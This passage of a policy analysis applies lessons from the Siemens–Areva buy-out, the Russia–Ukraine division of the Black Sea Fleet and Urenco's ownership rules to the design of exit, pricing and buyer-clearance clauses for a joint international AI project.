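The owner with the option also chooses when to use it, so it can time the deal to its advantage. A state whose engineers work inside the project will hear early that a training run has failed or succeeded. It can then use a put to sell before the valuer learns of a failure, or a call to buy before the valuer learns of a success. The contract can require the owners to disclose what they know, but the valuer would need to understand training runs well enough to notice omissions.

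### Faster valuers, formulas and later corrections

Most of these losses come from the delay, and a better contract could shorten it. Siemens and Areva spent about nine months failing to agree before an expert took over. A treaty could name its valuer at the start and have the project valued every three months, while no state yet knows whether it will be a buyer or a seller. That would also make the valuation harder to manipulate.

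In the overtaken case, if the project's value falls steadily from 100 to 20 over two years, it loses about 3.3 a month. A valuer who reported within one month would leave the price of a half share off by less than 2, instead of 40. A quick valuation works less well for sudden changes, because a successful training run can triple a project's value in the week after the notice. It also depends on the project having a market value. A valuer can estimate income from subscriptions, but if a state wants the model for its cyber command or intelligence services, that use won't appear in the accounts, and the state may refuse to describe it.

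A formula in the treaty gives a price on the first day and leaves nothing for an expert to decide. Suppose it repays the owners' costs, halved each year to allow for ageing. If the project cost 100, the formula prices it at 25 after two years, and a half share at 12.5. This is close to the true value of 10 if the model has been overtaken, but far too low if a half share is worth 150. Payment at book value, which the satellite organisation Intelsat used, can go wrong in the same way. Siemens reported a pre-tax profit of €1.52 billion on a sale for €1.62 billion, which suggests that it carried the stake on its books at only about €100 million. A formula that paid book value would have given Siemens about a sixteenth of the expert's price.

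The owners could instead correct the price after the sale. In the table, B pays 50 for A's half under the option. In one of the last two columns, the owners revalue the project when B pays and split the change in the half's value equally. In the other, B pays the half's full new value. Each cell shows what A receives and what B has left after paying.

| Value of the project when B pays | Price fixed at the notice | Half of the change shared | Price set at payment |
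|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (overtaken) | A 50, B −30 | A 30, B −10 | A 10, B 10 |
| 300 (much more valuable) | A 50, B 250 | A 100, B 200 | A 150, B 150 |

Sharing the change in value halves the error in both cases. Setting the price at payment removes the error, but A then carries all the risks of an owner for two years while B makes the decisions. The correction also needs a second valuation, of a project that only B can see into. An auditor could check B's income from customers, but if B has given the model to its armed forces, A cannot put a figure on what they gained, and B has an incentive to report a low one.

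Regular valuation and a shared correction would probably be enough to price the commercial part of a joint AI project between states that expect to keep dealing with each other. They do much less for a state that wants the model mainly for national security, which is the kind of state most likely to want a partner out.

### What Siemens took with it

Fieldfisher's *Post-term non-compete and confidentiality clauses* explains that when Siemens left Areva NP, all the assets, staff and know-how it had contributed, or that the venture had gained since, stayed there. But for eight years Siemens had seen the venture's confidential plans. Areva wanted a long ban on Siemens competing with the venture, arguing that the nuclear industry's long cycles justified it. Siemens complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, and in June 2012 the Commission made a settlement between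 the two companies binding.

The Commission thought a promise of secrecy was enough to protect technical know-how, because Siemens could be held to a duty not to use or pass on what it had learned. It thought such a promise was too weak for business information, such as Areva NP's plans and strategy, because Siemens couldn't avoid taking that information into account when planning its own business. So the Commission accepted a ban on competing, but only for three years and only for products that Areva NP made itself. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it found that after three years the information would be irrelevant or too uncertain to help.

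The distinction helps less with AI. According to the Polish-language summary of the European Commission's decision, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 18 czerwca 2012 r* (2012), there was too little evidence that Siemens had seen enough technical know-how to make competing easier. Areva had run the venture and supplied most of its knowledge. In a joint AI project, engineers from several states would probably train the model together. They would learn which data worked and which experiments had failed, and could avoid the same mistakes at home without copying any files. Even for nuclear technology, according to Fieldfisher's analysis, it was "not at all clear" why a secrecy promise was enough. A departing state might also keep a copy of the weights, which is discussed in the last part of the analysis of an international project.

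If a model leads for only seven weeks, knowledge of its settings loses value quickly, so a one-year ban on competing might protect the buyer as well as three years protected Areva. But knowledge of how to run a large training effort probably stays useful longer, and it is what a departing state would need most to build a competitor.

Siemens and Areva also had authorities above them. Siemens employed 8,300 people in France, had seven factories there and sold goods worth nearly €2.2 billion in its 2008 financial year, so a French court could have seized plenty if the company had refused to pay. Areva was similarly exposed in Germany, where it had about 8,000 staff. But courts generally can't seize another government's public property, and rival powers have no commission over them to rule that a ban has gone on too long or to punish a breach.

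A treaty could partly solve this problem by holding back some of the price. Suppose B pays 50 for A's half, but a neutral bank keeps 20 of it for the length of the ban on competing, much as the 2001 agreement put 40 per cent of the price at risk. If A builds a competing model, B gets the 20 back without having to seize anything. This works as long as competing is worth less than 20 to A. If a model of its own is worth 60 to A, because A's security depends on having one, A will compete even if the bank holds the whole price.

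Siemens itself took that risk for commercial reasons. It signed with Rosatom while 40 per cent of its price depended on keeping its promises, though it believed the non-compete clause was too long to be lawful. Somebody also has to establish the breach before the bank can release the money. That took the arbitrators 25 months, even though Siemens and Rosatom had announced their memorandum in a joint press release. If a state trained a model in secret, the bank would have to wait for proof from inspectors whom that state might never admit.

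## The Black Sea Fleet: a buy-out between a creditor state and its debtor

Siemens could wait two years for its money, but Ukraine owed about $3 billion, mostly for Russian gas, and was behind on its payments when it sold Russia most of its half of the Black Sea Fleet in 1997. The two states had commanded the fleet jointly since 1992, and Russia paid by cancelling part of the debt. They had no buy-sell clause, so they negotiated the sale. The weaknesses that lowered Ukraine's price would also have lowered it under a shotgun clause, probably further.

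### A navy with two commanders

The Black Sea Fleet was a Soviet force with its main base at Sevastopol in Crimea, a peninsula that the Soviet leadership had transferred from Russia to Ukraine in 1954. When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Russia and Ukraine both claimed the ships. Counts of the ships vary. *Ukraine, Russia, and the Black Sea Fleet Accords* (Felgenhauer, 1999) reports counts from 300 to 635. *How the Black Sea Fleet was split* (Zablotskyi, 2025) gives 883, but more than half were boats and harbour craft.

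In April 1992 the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, each issued a decree claiming the fleet, then suspended the decrees. In July the crew of one patrol ship raised the Ukrainian flag and sailed for Odessa, pursued by ships and planes from their fleet. That month Russia offered to split the ships 80:20 in its favour, and later 60:40. According to Felgenhauer, Ukraine refused both offers.

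On 3 August the presidents put the fleet under joint command for three years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia and Ukraine Agree To Joint Control of Fleet* reported that both states had to agree on the top appointments. Each therefore had a veto, like the owners of a company split fifty-fifty, and they had no rule for breaking a tie. By early September Ukraine was accusing the fleet's Russian-backed commander of violating the agreement and wanted to discuss replacing him. The following March its defence ministry was considering renouncing the arrangement. The ministry complained that Russia was moving equipment without consulting Ukraine and that Ukrainian money was paying for purely Russian purposes.

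In June 1993 the Russian and Ukrainian presidents gave up on sharing the fleet and agreed to divide it equally, starting that September. The Los Angeles Times article *Russia, Ukraine to Split Black Sea Fleet Down the Middle* (1993) treated this as an admission that joint control had failed. The new agreement soon collapsed too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' guide *Black Sea Fleet (BSF)*, Russian naval officers objected to handing over any ships, and Ukrainian commanders objected to losing territory at the bases. In July the Russian parliament voted 166 to 0 to declare Sevastopol a Russian city, and Yeltsin said he was ashamed of the vote.

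Later talks still started from the even split. The two governments mostly argued about how much of Ukraine's half Russia would buy, and on what terms Russian ships could stay in Crimea.

### Massandra and the gas debt

Nine days before the presidents agreed on the even split, Russian military intelligence sent the chairman of a parliamentary committee the Russian General Staff's *Memo on the Problem of the Black Sea Fleet* (1993). According to the memo, Russia supplied 95 per cent of the fleet's weapons and ammunition, 85 per cent of its fuel and 80 per cent of its spare parts. It suggested that Ukraine's inability to support the fleet alone "might be used as pressure on Kiev", and that Russia could also question the 1954 transfer of Crimea if Ukraine refused to share the bases. The memo was advice, not an order, so it shows only that some Russian officials saw this dependence as leverage.

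Russia used gas as leverage. The presidents met again on 3 September 1993 at Massandra in Crimea. The Los Angeles Times article *CRIMEA*, published just before the meeting, reported that Russia had sharply cut gas exports to Ukraine the week before to press for payment.

In *Historical Struggle for the Black Sea Fleet* (2007), Yuri Dubinin, Russia's chief negotiator from that autumn, quotes the protocol that the presidents signed there. By his account, Russia would use the whole fleet and its Crimean bases, and would pay for the half that earlier agreements had given to Ukraine. Zablotskyi describes the meeting as an ultimatum to Ukraine to repay its gas debt at once or settle it with its share of the fleet. Ukraine's defence minister, Kostyantyn Morozov, protested that the fleet was not a commodity to be traded for gas. The prime minister, Leonid Kuchma, dismissed this as Morozov's personal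 opinion.

The two sides may not have agreed on anything. Felgenhauer reports that Morozov, by then out of office, said in March 1994 that the Massandra accords did not exist and that the presidents had only talked. Dubinin's quotation shows that a text existed, but the text only required the delegations to draft an agreement within a month. Ukraine's parliament condemned the deal, and the two governments never carried it out.

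### What Russia paid

In April 1994 the dispute came close to fighting. A Russian survey ship left Odessa with navigational equipment on board, and Ukrainian vessels tried to stop it. Dubinin calls this a hostile act against a ship on a routine assignment, while the Ukrainians accused the ship's crew of piracy. Two nights later Ukrainian troops seized a maintenance base near Odessa.

Within a week the presidents signed another agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Kiev-Moscow Pact Gives Russia Most of Black Sea Fleet* reported that Ukraine would keep 15 to 20 per cent of the vessels and sell Russia the rest of its half. By then Ukraine owed more than $3.2 billion for oil and gas and had paid nothing towards the fleet's upkeep since December. Kravchuk said Ukraine would take what it could afford to support.

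The talks then stalled over the bases, and Kuchma replaced Kravchuk as Ukraine's president. In June 1995 he and Yeltsin agreed that Ukraine would keep 18.3 per cent of the fleet and Russia 81.7 per cent. Ukraine's share was slightly smaller than the 20 per cent it had refused in 1992, but Russia now accepted that Ukraine had owned half and had to be paid for the difference. Jamestown Foundation's *A New Deal on the Black Sea Fleet* commented at the time that Ukraine had conceded little new and that Russia had again rescheduled Ukraine's energy debt. Zablotskyi counts 137 vessels for Ukraine and 388 for Russia, which would give Ukraine 26 per cent, so the official percentage probably covers a narrower group of ships.

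On 28 May 1997 the two prime ministers signed three agreements, which Felgenhauer summarises. Russia credited Ukraine with $526 million for the ships it took over and leased bases in and around Sevastopol for 20 years at $97.75 million a year. It also credited $200 million, which Felgenhauer describes as payment for the nuclear weapons Ukraine gave up in 1992. The Jamestown Foundation, reporting the ratification in 1999, counted both credits as payment for fleet assets. The credits and the rent went towards reducing Ukraine's debt, although some accounts describe Russia buying ships with cash. Over the full 20 years, the credits and rent would have cancelled about $2.7 billion, before interest.

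Zablotskyi argues that the price was far too low. He puts the fleet's core assets at $60 billion or more and writes that Russia imposed a figure of $26.1 billion on the working groups. On the Russian figure, the 31.7 per cent of the fleet that Ukraine sold would be worth about $8.3 billion, nearly sixteen times the $526 million price. But neither valuation was a market price. Most of the ships were old, and Russia was the only serious buyer. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia, Ukraine Settle Fleet Dispute* reports that a Yeltsin adviser called the fleet a "black hole" that neither country could finance. Zablotskyi himself reports that Ukraine could make only 28 of its vessels seaworthy. The ships Ukraine sold were therefore worth much less to it than $8.3 billion, though possibly more than $526 million.

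The rent is better evidence of unequal bargaining power. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Russia, Ukraine Report Agreement on Black Sea Fleet* cites a Ukrainian news agency's report that Russia had offered $72 million a year while Ukraine wanted $453 million. The agreed rent was only about 7 per cent of the way from Russia's offer to Ukraine's demand.

### Coercion or settlement?

Felgenhauer retells a joke from the signing ceremonies in which a Russian and a Ukrainian find $1,000 in the street. The Russian suggests they split it like brothers, and the Ukrainian says he would rather split it 50-50.

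Many Ukrainians still see the deal that way. Pavlo Lakiychuk, a security expert at a Ukrainian think tank, told Hromadske Radio (2024) that the gas debts were "mythical" and that the basing agreement had been a "time bomb". Dubinin calls the 1995 agreement a mutually acceptable balance of interests. In his account, Ukraine stalled because it expected delay to help it, while Russia had little to offer until it tied the fleet to a friendship treaty. Ukraine wanted the treaty because it would confirm its borders, and Russia refused to sign until the two had reached a settlement on the fleet.

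The debt was real, and Ukraine's own finance ministry was still recording part of it two decades later. A supplier may reasonably stop delivering to a customer who doesn't pay. Felgenhauer also thinks that Ukraine cared more about sovereignty than about ships it couldn't maintain. Selling most of them for debt relief and recognised borders was a sensible choice for a country in that position. Ukraine chose freely, but Russia had narrowed its options by cutting off gas and questioning its title to Crimea.

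### How unequal means lower the price

A shotgun clause gives little protection to a responder that can't afford to buy. If A and B each own half of a project worth 100 and B can raise only 10, A can name a price of 11 for a half share and B has to sell.

A can safely name a low price only if it knows how little money B has. Suppose A knows only that B can raise between 0 and 50, with every amount equally likely. If A names a price p, B can afford to buy with probability 1 − p/50, which leaves A with p. Otherwise B has to sell, and A ends with 100 − p. On average A can expect 3p − p²/25, which is highest at a price of 37.5. If B has only 10, it would then get 37.5 for its half. But governments publish their budgets, and a creditor has a good idea of what its debtor can pay, so A would probably offer less.

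Debt makes the problem worse because the creditor can choose when to collect. If B has 30 in cash but owes A 25, A can demand repayment and then invoke the clause. B has 5 left, so A can name a price of 6, which B cannot match, instead of 31. A creditor can also pay by cancelling debt, as Russia did. If A expects to recover only half of what B owes, cancelling 11 of the debt costs A about 5.5.

Suppose instead that B has plenty of money, but the project runs on fuel and parts that only A supplies. A would stop supplying them after a separation, so the project would then be worth only 20 to B. At a price p, B ends with 20 − p if it buys and p if it sells, so it sells at any price above 10. A can name 11 again, even though B could have paid 50. Ukraine would have faced this problem with Soviet warships. A state that bought out its partners in an AI project would face it too if one of them controlled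 the chip supply.

The supplies A threatens to withhold need not be for the project. Suppose the project is worth 100 to B, which could run it alone, but A would cut off B's gas if B bought, causing B a loss of 45. Buying would leave B with 55 − p, so B sells at any price above 27.5, and A names 28. The threat works only if B believes it, and B might doubt it because A would also lose income by stopping gas sales. Ukraine had good reason to believe such a threat in September 1993.

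A Texas shoot-out, with its sealed bids, protects the poorer owner no better than a shotgun clause does. If B has only 10, A can win by bidding 11. If A knows only that B has between 0 and 50 and expects it to bid everything, A's best bid is about 33, and B would do slightly worse than under the shotgun clause. The procedure gives the project to the owner who can pay more, even if the other needs it more.

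Ukraine was short of money, in debt, and dependent on Russia for gas and for the fleet's supplies. But it could still refuse an offer, a protection that shotgun and buy-sell clauses would have removed. It rejected an 80:20 split and let the Massandra deal lapse, and by 1997 it had won rent and an acknowledgement of its borders. Under a shotgun clause, it might have had only weeks to find the money to buy Russia out or sell its own share.

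### Repairing the clause for a poorer owner

Being poor shouldn't matter much if B can borrow. At a price of 11, B could buy A's half and own a project worth 100, so any lender should be glad to advance the money. The low price works only if lenders stay away, as they might with a navy, because a bank can't easily repossess or sell a warship. The United States might have helped Ukraine. Felgenhauer records that by 1995 it had committed $700 million in aid to the country, more than Russia eventually credited for the ships. That aid was meant for Ukraine's economic transition, and it would not have replaced Russian ammunition or gas. A lender to a joint AI project would raise a further problem, because the other members would have to approve whoever might end up holding the model, a question that Urenco's owners have already faced.

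The treaty could also let the buyer pay over several years. If the project earns 12 a year and B can spend all of it on the purchase, B could pay A 50 in a little over four years, ignoring interest. Paying in installments suits a model that earns fees from customers better than a fleet, which only costs money. But it also makes the seller a lender to its former partner, so when the richer state buys, the poorer one has to rely on it to keep paying for years after the separation.

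A price floor is the simplest protection. If the treaty forbids any price below 45 for a half share, A has to pay 45 however weak B is. The table shows the price A would name in each example.

| B's weakness | No repair | B can borrow or pay over time | Floor of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can raise only 10 | 11 | 50 | 45 |
| Has 30 but owes A 25, due now | 6 | 50 | 45 |
| Needs A's parts to run the project | 11 | 11 | 45 |
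| Would lose A's gas if it bought | 28 | 28 | 45 |

Loans and instalments only help an owner who is short of money. The price floor also protects an owner who depends on the other's supplies, but it has to match the project's value. If competitors overtake the model and the whole project is worth only 40, no one will offer the floor of 45 for half of it, and the deadlock continues. An expert could reset the floor regularly, but experts can disagree, as the estimates of $26.1 billion and $60 billion for the fleet show. The treaty could also commit A to keep supplying parts or chips for several years after a sale, which would make the project worth more to B if B trusts the commitment.

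Even with a good price floor, the weaker state is always the one that leaves. It gets a fair sum but loses access to the project. That might be acceptable if it wanted the income, but much less so if it joined because it needed the technology.

### A settlement that lasted until 2014

The 1997 agreements were to run for 20 years and then renew for five unless one side gave a year's notice, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Naval Force Levels in Ukraine Codified*. Both states mostly kept to them for nearly 17 years. In 2010 they extended the lease by 25 years, and Russia again paid through gas, with a discount of $100 per 1,000 cubic metres.

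Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. On 28 March, The Moscow Times' *Russia to Abolish Black Sea Fleet Deals With Ukraine* (2014) reported that the Kremlin was preparing to end the 1997 agreements and the extension. Russia now claimed to own the port it had been leasing. According to Zablotskyi, Ukraine lost over 80 per cent of its fleet and nearly all its naval facilities on the coast, and the Russian ships based in Crimea played a crucial part in the occupation. Russia later returned some of the seized vessels, most of them outdated. Ukraine therefore lost its rent and most of the ships it had kept when the fleet was divided.

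Ukraine could still withhold repayment of its debt to Russia. Russia had paid its rent by reducing that debt, so Ukraine still owed whatever the lease had not yet paid off. Interfax-Ukraine's *No instrument to repay Ukraine's debt tied to Black Sea fleet* reported that $605.86 million was outstanding when the yearly offsets stopped, and that the finance ministry had no means of repaying it. Ukraine kept the debt on its books but paid nothing. The debt had weakened Ukraine's position in the 1990s, but now it limited Ukraine's losses from Russia's withdrawal, although the sum was trivial compared with the loss of Crimea.

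The fleet was also easier to divide than an AI model would be. The two navies could count out the ships, and Ukraine could sell most of its half and still keep some that worked. Anyone watching the harbour could see which flag a ship flew. Model weights don't divide into smaller working models, and a state could break an agreement by keeping a copy without other states seeing it.

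## Urenco: who may buy into a uranium enrichment company owned under a treaty

Russia was the only serious buyer for Ukraine's ships, but Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations, attracted interest from several countries when its owners decided to sell in 2013. The owners and the three governments behind the company spent three years arguing over which buyers to accept and how much power a buyer would have, and nobody bought a share.

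Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the kind of atom that reactors and bombs depend on. Gas centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. The same kind of machine can produce both, so a company that enriches uranium for power stations also has the means to make material for weapons.

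### Three thirds and a committee

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 and set up Urenco under it. The company has a plant in each of the three countries and, since 2010, one in New Mexico. The UK government's *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer* put its share of the world market at about 31 per cent in 2013. The British and Dutch governments each hold a third of the shares through holding companies. The German energy companies RWE and E.ON share the last third, and the German government holds none.

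The treaty, which the UK government published as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each state, or a company it nominates, the right to take part on equal terms. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the business and makes every decision unanimously. Any change in the company's ownership needs the committee's approval, so each government, including Germany's, which owns no shares, can veto a sale. The committee also decides whether information or equipment may leave the three countries.

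The treaty has no buy-sell clause. Governments that disagree about its meaning first take the dispute to the committee, then negotiate, and then go to arbitration, unless one of them objects on security grounds. After ten years any government may withdraw with a year's notice, and the three must negotiate over the consequences. The treaty sets neither a price nor a way of finding one. Its rules on secrecy and peaceful use stay in force until the governments agree on replacements. A shotgun clause would have clashed with the right to take part equally, because it would leave one state holding another's third.

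The governments had reason to watch who gained access to the company. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s and stole centrifuge designs. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, write that the stolen technology went into secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran. This spread of a dangerous technology to new holders is called proliferation. Khan never owned a share in Urenco, but a hostile owner could do the same damage if its shares gave it access to the designs.

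### Why every owner wanted to sell

Britain had thought about selling its stake for years. According to World Nuclear News' *UK decides on Urenco sale*, the idea became serious in 2009, when Gordon Brown's government, short of money, included Urenco in a £16 billion list of public assets for sale. Fallon (2013), the energy minister, told the House of Commons on 22 April 2013 that the government kept shares in companies only where owning them served a policy aim. Urenco was profitable, having earned more than €1 billion before tax the year before. Fallon required the sale to protect Britain's security and non-proliferation interests and to give taxpayers good value.

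RWE and E.ON had wanted to leave Urenco for over a decade, and Germany's decision in 2011 to give up nuclear power made them commit to leaving. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, press reports named possible buyers in Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. They also cite estimates that the company was worth around $15 billion, or about €11 billion at the time. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch agree with Britain on selling stake in uranium enricher* (2013) reported a lower estimate, that the sale could raise between €6 billion and €9 billion. An expert setting the price for a put option, as in the Siemens case, would have had to choose from a wide range.

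The Dutch government still wanted to keep its shares in 2012, but a year later the finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, told parliament that he meant to sell them. His letter, the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Deelnemingenbeleid Rijksoverheid* (2013), attributes the change to what the other owners were doing. With a third of the shares each, the British and Dutch governments could together appoint most of the board, block any shareholders' resolution and keep unwelcome investors from gaining real control. If Britain and the German companies sold, the Netherlands would be a minority owner among new and probably private shareholders, which Dijsselbloem called very undesirable. He also ruled out buying more shares because of the cost to the budget.

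The Dutch state was in much the same position as a responder who can't afford to buy under a shotgun clause. It couldn't buy the others out and didn't want to remain a shareholder alongside unfamiliar owners, so it prepared to sell. But unlike that responder, it had no contractual deadline, and its seat on the Joint Committee let it block a sale. It used that power to bargain over what the new owners could do.

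Selling together was also expected to bring in more money, since buyers usually pay extra for control of a company. Dijsselbloem therefore proposed that the owners offer all the shares at once. They would prepare a private sale and a stock-exchange listing in parallel, so that competition between the two would raise the price.

### The powers a buyer would not get

Dijsselbloem's condition was that the three governments keep, by other means, the influence Britain and the Netherlands had held through their shares. The table gives the main powers he wanted for the governments, as listed in his letter, and what each would mean for a buyer.

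| Power for the three governments | Effect on a buyer |
|---|---|
| Approve each shareholder and the size of its holding, and take away its votes | It could pay for a say in the company and then lose it |
| Approve any later purchase or sale | It could resell only to buyers the governments accept |
| Approve directors, and dismiss them if they put security at risk | It could not choose the management freely |
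| Check contracts for enriched uranium and sales of vital assets | It could not choose its customers freely |
| Stop activities, or order work and research for safety reasons | It might have to pay for work that earns nothing |
| Approve changes to the company's structure | It could not reorganise or split up the business |

According to Hibbs and Rengifo, British and German officials and interested buyers told the Dutch that no prospective owner would accept such terms. The terms also undermined Dijsselbloem's plan to get a better price. Suppose Urenco is worth 90 to investors who leave the management alone, and a buyer would pay 110 to control it. If the governments keep the power to pick directors, veto contracts and cancel votes, the buyer would get little control for the extra 20, and offers fall back towards 90. They may fall further, because an owner that needs permission to resell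 will get less when it leaves.

The Dutch had a good answer to part of this, since two of the governments already controlled the company through their votes and the list mostly preserved powers they had. A government also needs some way to act if a shareholder turns out to be working for a hostile state. But the Dutch couldn't keep those powers and also sell them.

### How the attempt ended

Over the following months, the plan met opposition in the Dutch parliament. City A.M.'s *Urenco stake sell-off plan stalls again* reported that Mei Li Vos, an MP in the governing coalition, saw no reason to sell. The governments kept negotiating, and in the summer of 2016 they agreed on a package of laws that would grant most of what the Dutch had asked for. Germany added the condition that the company's new structure rule out a stock-exchange listing.

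E.ON and RWE rejected this in a letter of 13 October 2016, mainly because of the ban on a listing. The economics minister, Henk Kamp, told parliament in a letter of 31 October that he could not submit the bill because the new structure needed the consent of every shareholder (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Deelnemingenbeleid rijksoverheid*, 2016).

Kamp explained the quarrel over the listing in written answers to MPs, recorded in *Deelnemingenbeleid rijksoverheid* (2017) by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. Anyone can buy shares in a listed company on any trading day, and the German government doubted that German law would let it check, suspend and remove such shareholders. Britain and the Netherlands would have accepted a listing under certain conditions. E.ON and RWE wanted the option because a listing would open the sale to many more investors.

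Opposition MPs asked how one private owner could block three states. Kamp replied that the companies had blocked only a change to Urenco's structure, which required their agreement, and not any change to the treaties. The bill's failure still held up every sale, including Britain's, because the parties had agreed in 2013 that no one would sell until safeguards against proliferation were in place. Britain, E.ON and RWE still wanted to sell in 2017, while the Dutch had dropped the idea for the time being.

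Dutch MPs continued to worry about unknown buyers. In a January 2018 debate, published by the Dutch nuclear archive Laka (2018), one Christian Democrat mentioned reports of Japanese and American interest. He trusted his own minister not to sell to an outsider but did not know what the other shareholders might do. The reported interest led to no sale, and the British, Dutch and German sides still held a third each in June 2026, according to the foreign minister's letter, *Opwerking van radioactief materiaal* (Berendsen, 2026).

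### A quarrel about use

Tom Berendsen wrote that letter because of a new request from Britain, which wanted Urenco's help to produce reactor fuel for defence. The company announced the request on 29 June 2026. British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, which has come from the United States since Britain stopped producing its own in 1962. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* links the request to doubts about whether the American supply will last.

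The treaty bars Urenco from making weapon-grade uranium for bombs, but the ban doesn't cover submarine fuel. It also bars the member states from using centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, which doesn't rule out a military plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, concludes that the treaties give the partners no clear power to stop Britain from building a separate plant. The partners could refuse to supply centrifuges for it, because the company that makes them belongs half to Urenco and half to the French firm Orano, formerly Areva, and governments can tell their representatives how to vote.

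The Dutch government raised no objection. Berendsen told parliament that Britain had reserved the right, when Urenco was founded, to use the technology for defence, and that the company had to cooperate. taz's *Deutscher Urananreicherer* reports that Germany's opposition Left party called the request a breach of a taboo, and that one of its MPs, Mareike Hermeier, argued that the unanimity rule gives Berlin a veto. The German government replied that Britain did not plan to use uranium enriched in Germany.

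None of the states tried to buy another out over this. Britain could do the military work in a plant of its own while the partners went on running the civilian business, so they didn't have to settle whether the work was right. A joint AI project could try to handle a disputed military use the same way, by letting one state run the model for its armed forces at its own expense. That would satisfy partners who only want to stay out of the work, but not a partner who fears the result, such as a state that expects to be the target.

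In November 2026 dpa-AFX's *'Welt': Bund könnte Eons und RWEs Anteil an Urenco für 4 Milliarden* (2026) relayed a report in Die Welt that the private owners, RWE and E.ON, wanted to sell, partly because the growing military work made them uneasy. Germany's draft federal budget for 2027 had just gained a €4 billion line for buying and holding shares in energy companies. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Berichte* (2026) added that sources in the German parliament had confirmed a plan for the state to buy the two companies' one-third stake. On 13 November the ministries and both companies were still declining to comment.

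### What a clearance rule does to the price

Germany's plan to take shares in Urenco shows how few buyers the partners would accept. The Swedish news site Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan* relays a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt, based on government sources, that Americans were interested in buying into Urenco, that Britain asked Berlin to keep the company under European control, and that the German government then quickly agreed to take the shares. The United States was therefore unwelcome as an owner even though it is an ally and already hosts one of Urenco's plants.

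Each buyer the partners rule out lowers the expected price. Suppose an owner must sell a share it has no use for. Each possible buyer values the share at an amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. In open bidding, the winner pays about as much as the second-highest bidder was willing to pay, which averages 100(n − 1)/(n + 1) with n bidders.

A seller that is free to refuse can do better by setting a minimum price, and in this example the best minimum is 50. In the third column, a failed sale counts as zero.

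| Cleared bidders | Average price, seller must sell | Average receipts with a minimum of 50 | Chance that nobody buys at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67 | 67 | 3% |
| 3 | 50 | 53 | 13% |
| 2 | 33 | 42 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 50% |

If security checks cut five bidders to two, the price halves. If they clear only one buyer, an owner that has to sell gets whatever that buyer offers. A minimum price helps most when there are few bidders, but a single bidder will refuse to pay it half the time, leaving the owners in deadlock.

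In the German case, the buyer also controls who else may bid. UA.News' *German government considers buying a third of Urenco* reports that E.ON's chief executive, Leonhard Birnbaum, would consider a sale only with the federal government's consent. Berlin could therefore reject every other bidder and make the only offer. Yet €4 billion doesn't look like an attempt to force a low price. If all of it pays for the shares, it values the company at €12 billion, slightly more than the estimate that Hibbs and Rengifo cited in 2013, although Urenco's business may have changed a lot since then. RWE and E.ON can also refuse, as Ukraine could, and keep collecting dividends. The Dutch state expected €70 million in dividends from its third in 2013.

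### When the responder may not buy

A shotgun clause has only two possible buyers, so a clearance rule can leave just one. Suppose a project is worth 100 and the other states would clear only A to hold it. A can offer 1 for B's half, and B has to sell at that price, however much money it has, because it isn't cleared to buy A's half instead.

A treaty could let B nominate a cleared state, C, to buy in its place. Suppose C would pay up to 40 for A's half and share the project with B. If A names a price of 1, C buys A's half, worth 50, for 1. To keep C out, A has to name more than 40, say 41, and B gets 41 instead of 1. This protection depends on how much C would pay. If C would pay no more than 20, A can name 21, and B gets only that.

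Under a rule like Urenco's, every member, including A, can veto new owners. A could reject C as a security risk, name a price of 1 and buy B's half for almost nothing. The other members might not be able to tell whether A's objection was honest, since intelligence services rarely publish their reasons.

The states could try to avoid this by agreeing on a list of cleared buyers when they sign the treaty, before anyone knows who will be selling. At that point, A has no reason to exclude a state that it might later want as its own nominee. But security judgments go out of date, and a friendly government may lose an election or change sides. Few security services would accept a list that they could not revise, and if A can revise it after a deadlock, A regains its veto.

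A better rule would let A keep its veto but require it to match any offer it rejects. If C makes a binding offer of 40 and A rejects C, A has to pay B at least 40 itself. A could then still block a buyer for security reasons, though it would have to spend money to do so. If everyone knows that A will never accept C, C can safely offer 90 to push up the price, so an independent valuer could set a cap. The rule doesn't help if no other state is cleared to buy, which seems likely for a model that its owners consider as dangerous as a weapon.

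### Shares without secrets

The owners could also change what a buyer gets. In 2005 Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and France signed the Treaty of Cardiff, which let Urenco share its centrifuge technology with Areva. The technology went into a separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which the two firms own equally. ETC designs and builds the centrifuges, and its owners run plants that use them. In principle these plants are "black boxes", meaning the firm operating one has no access to the technology inside.

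The treaty, published as the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), requires the four governments to ensure that no present or future shareholder of ETC, direct or indirect, gets classified information because of its shares. A buyer of Urenco shares would own part of ETC indirectly, so the ban would apply to it. A committee of the four governments must unanimously approve any change in control of ETC.

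Hibbs and Rengifo argued from this that selling Urenco was very unlikely to spread the technology. A new shareholder would receive income and a say in ordinary business, but no access to designs. It might press for an enrichment plant in its own country, but all three Almelo governments would have to agree. It also could not easily get the treaties weakened, because the Joint Committee and the Cardiff committee are made up of governments and act unanimously. RWE and E.ON had held a third of the company without ever challenging the governments' authority over secrets, and Hibbs and Rengifo saw no reason to expect new owners to behave differently.

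Hibbs and Rengifo acknowledged that ETC had shared limited classified information with people building the centrifuges and with American regulators, who needed to know that the New Mexico plant was safe. They also acknowledged that new shareholders might press the Joint Committee for looser oversight. They therefore recommended a further agreement among the three governments to spell out their duties.

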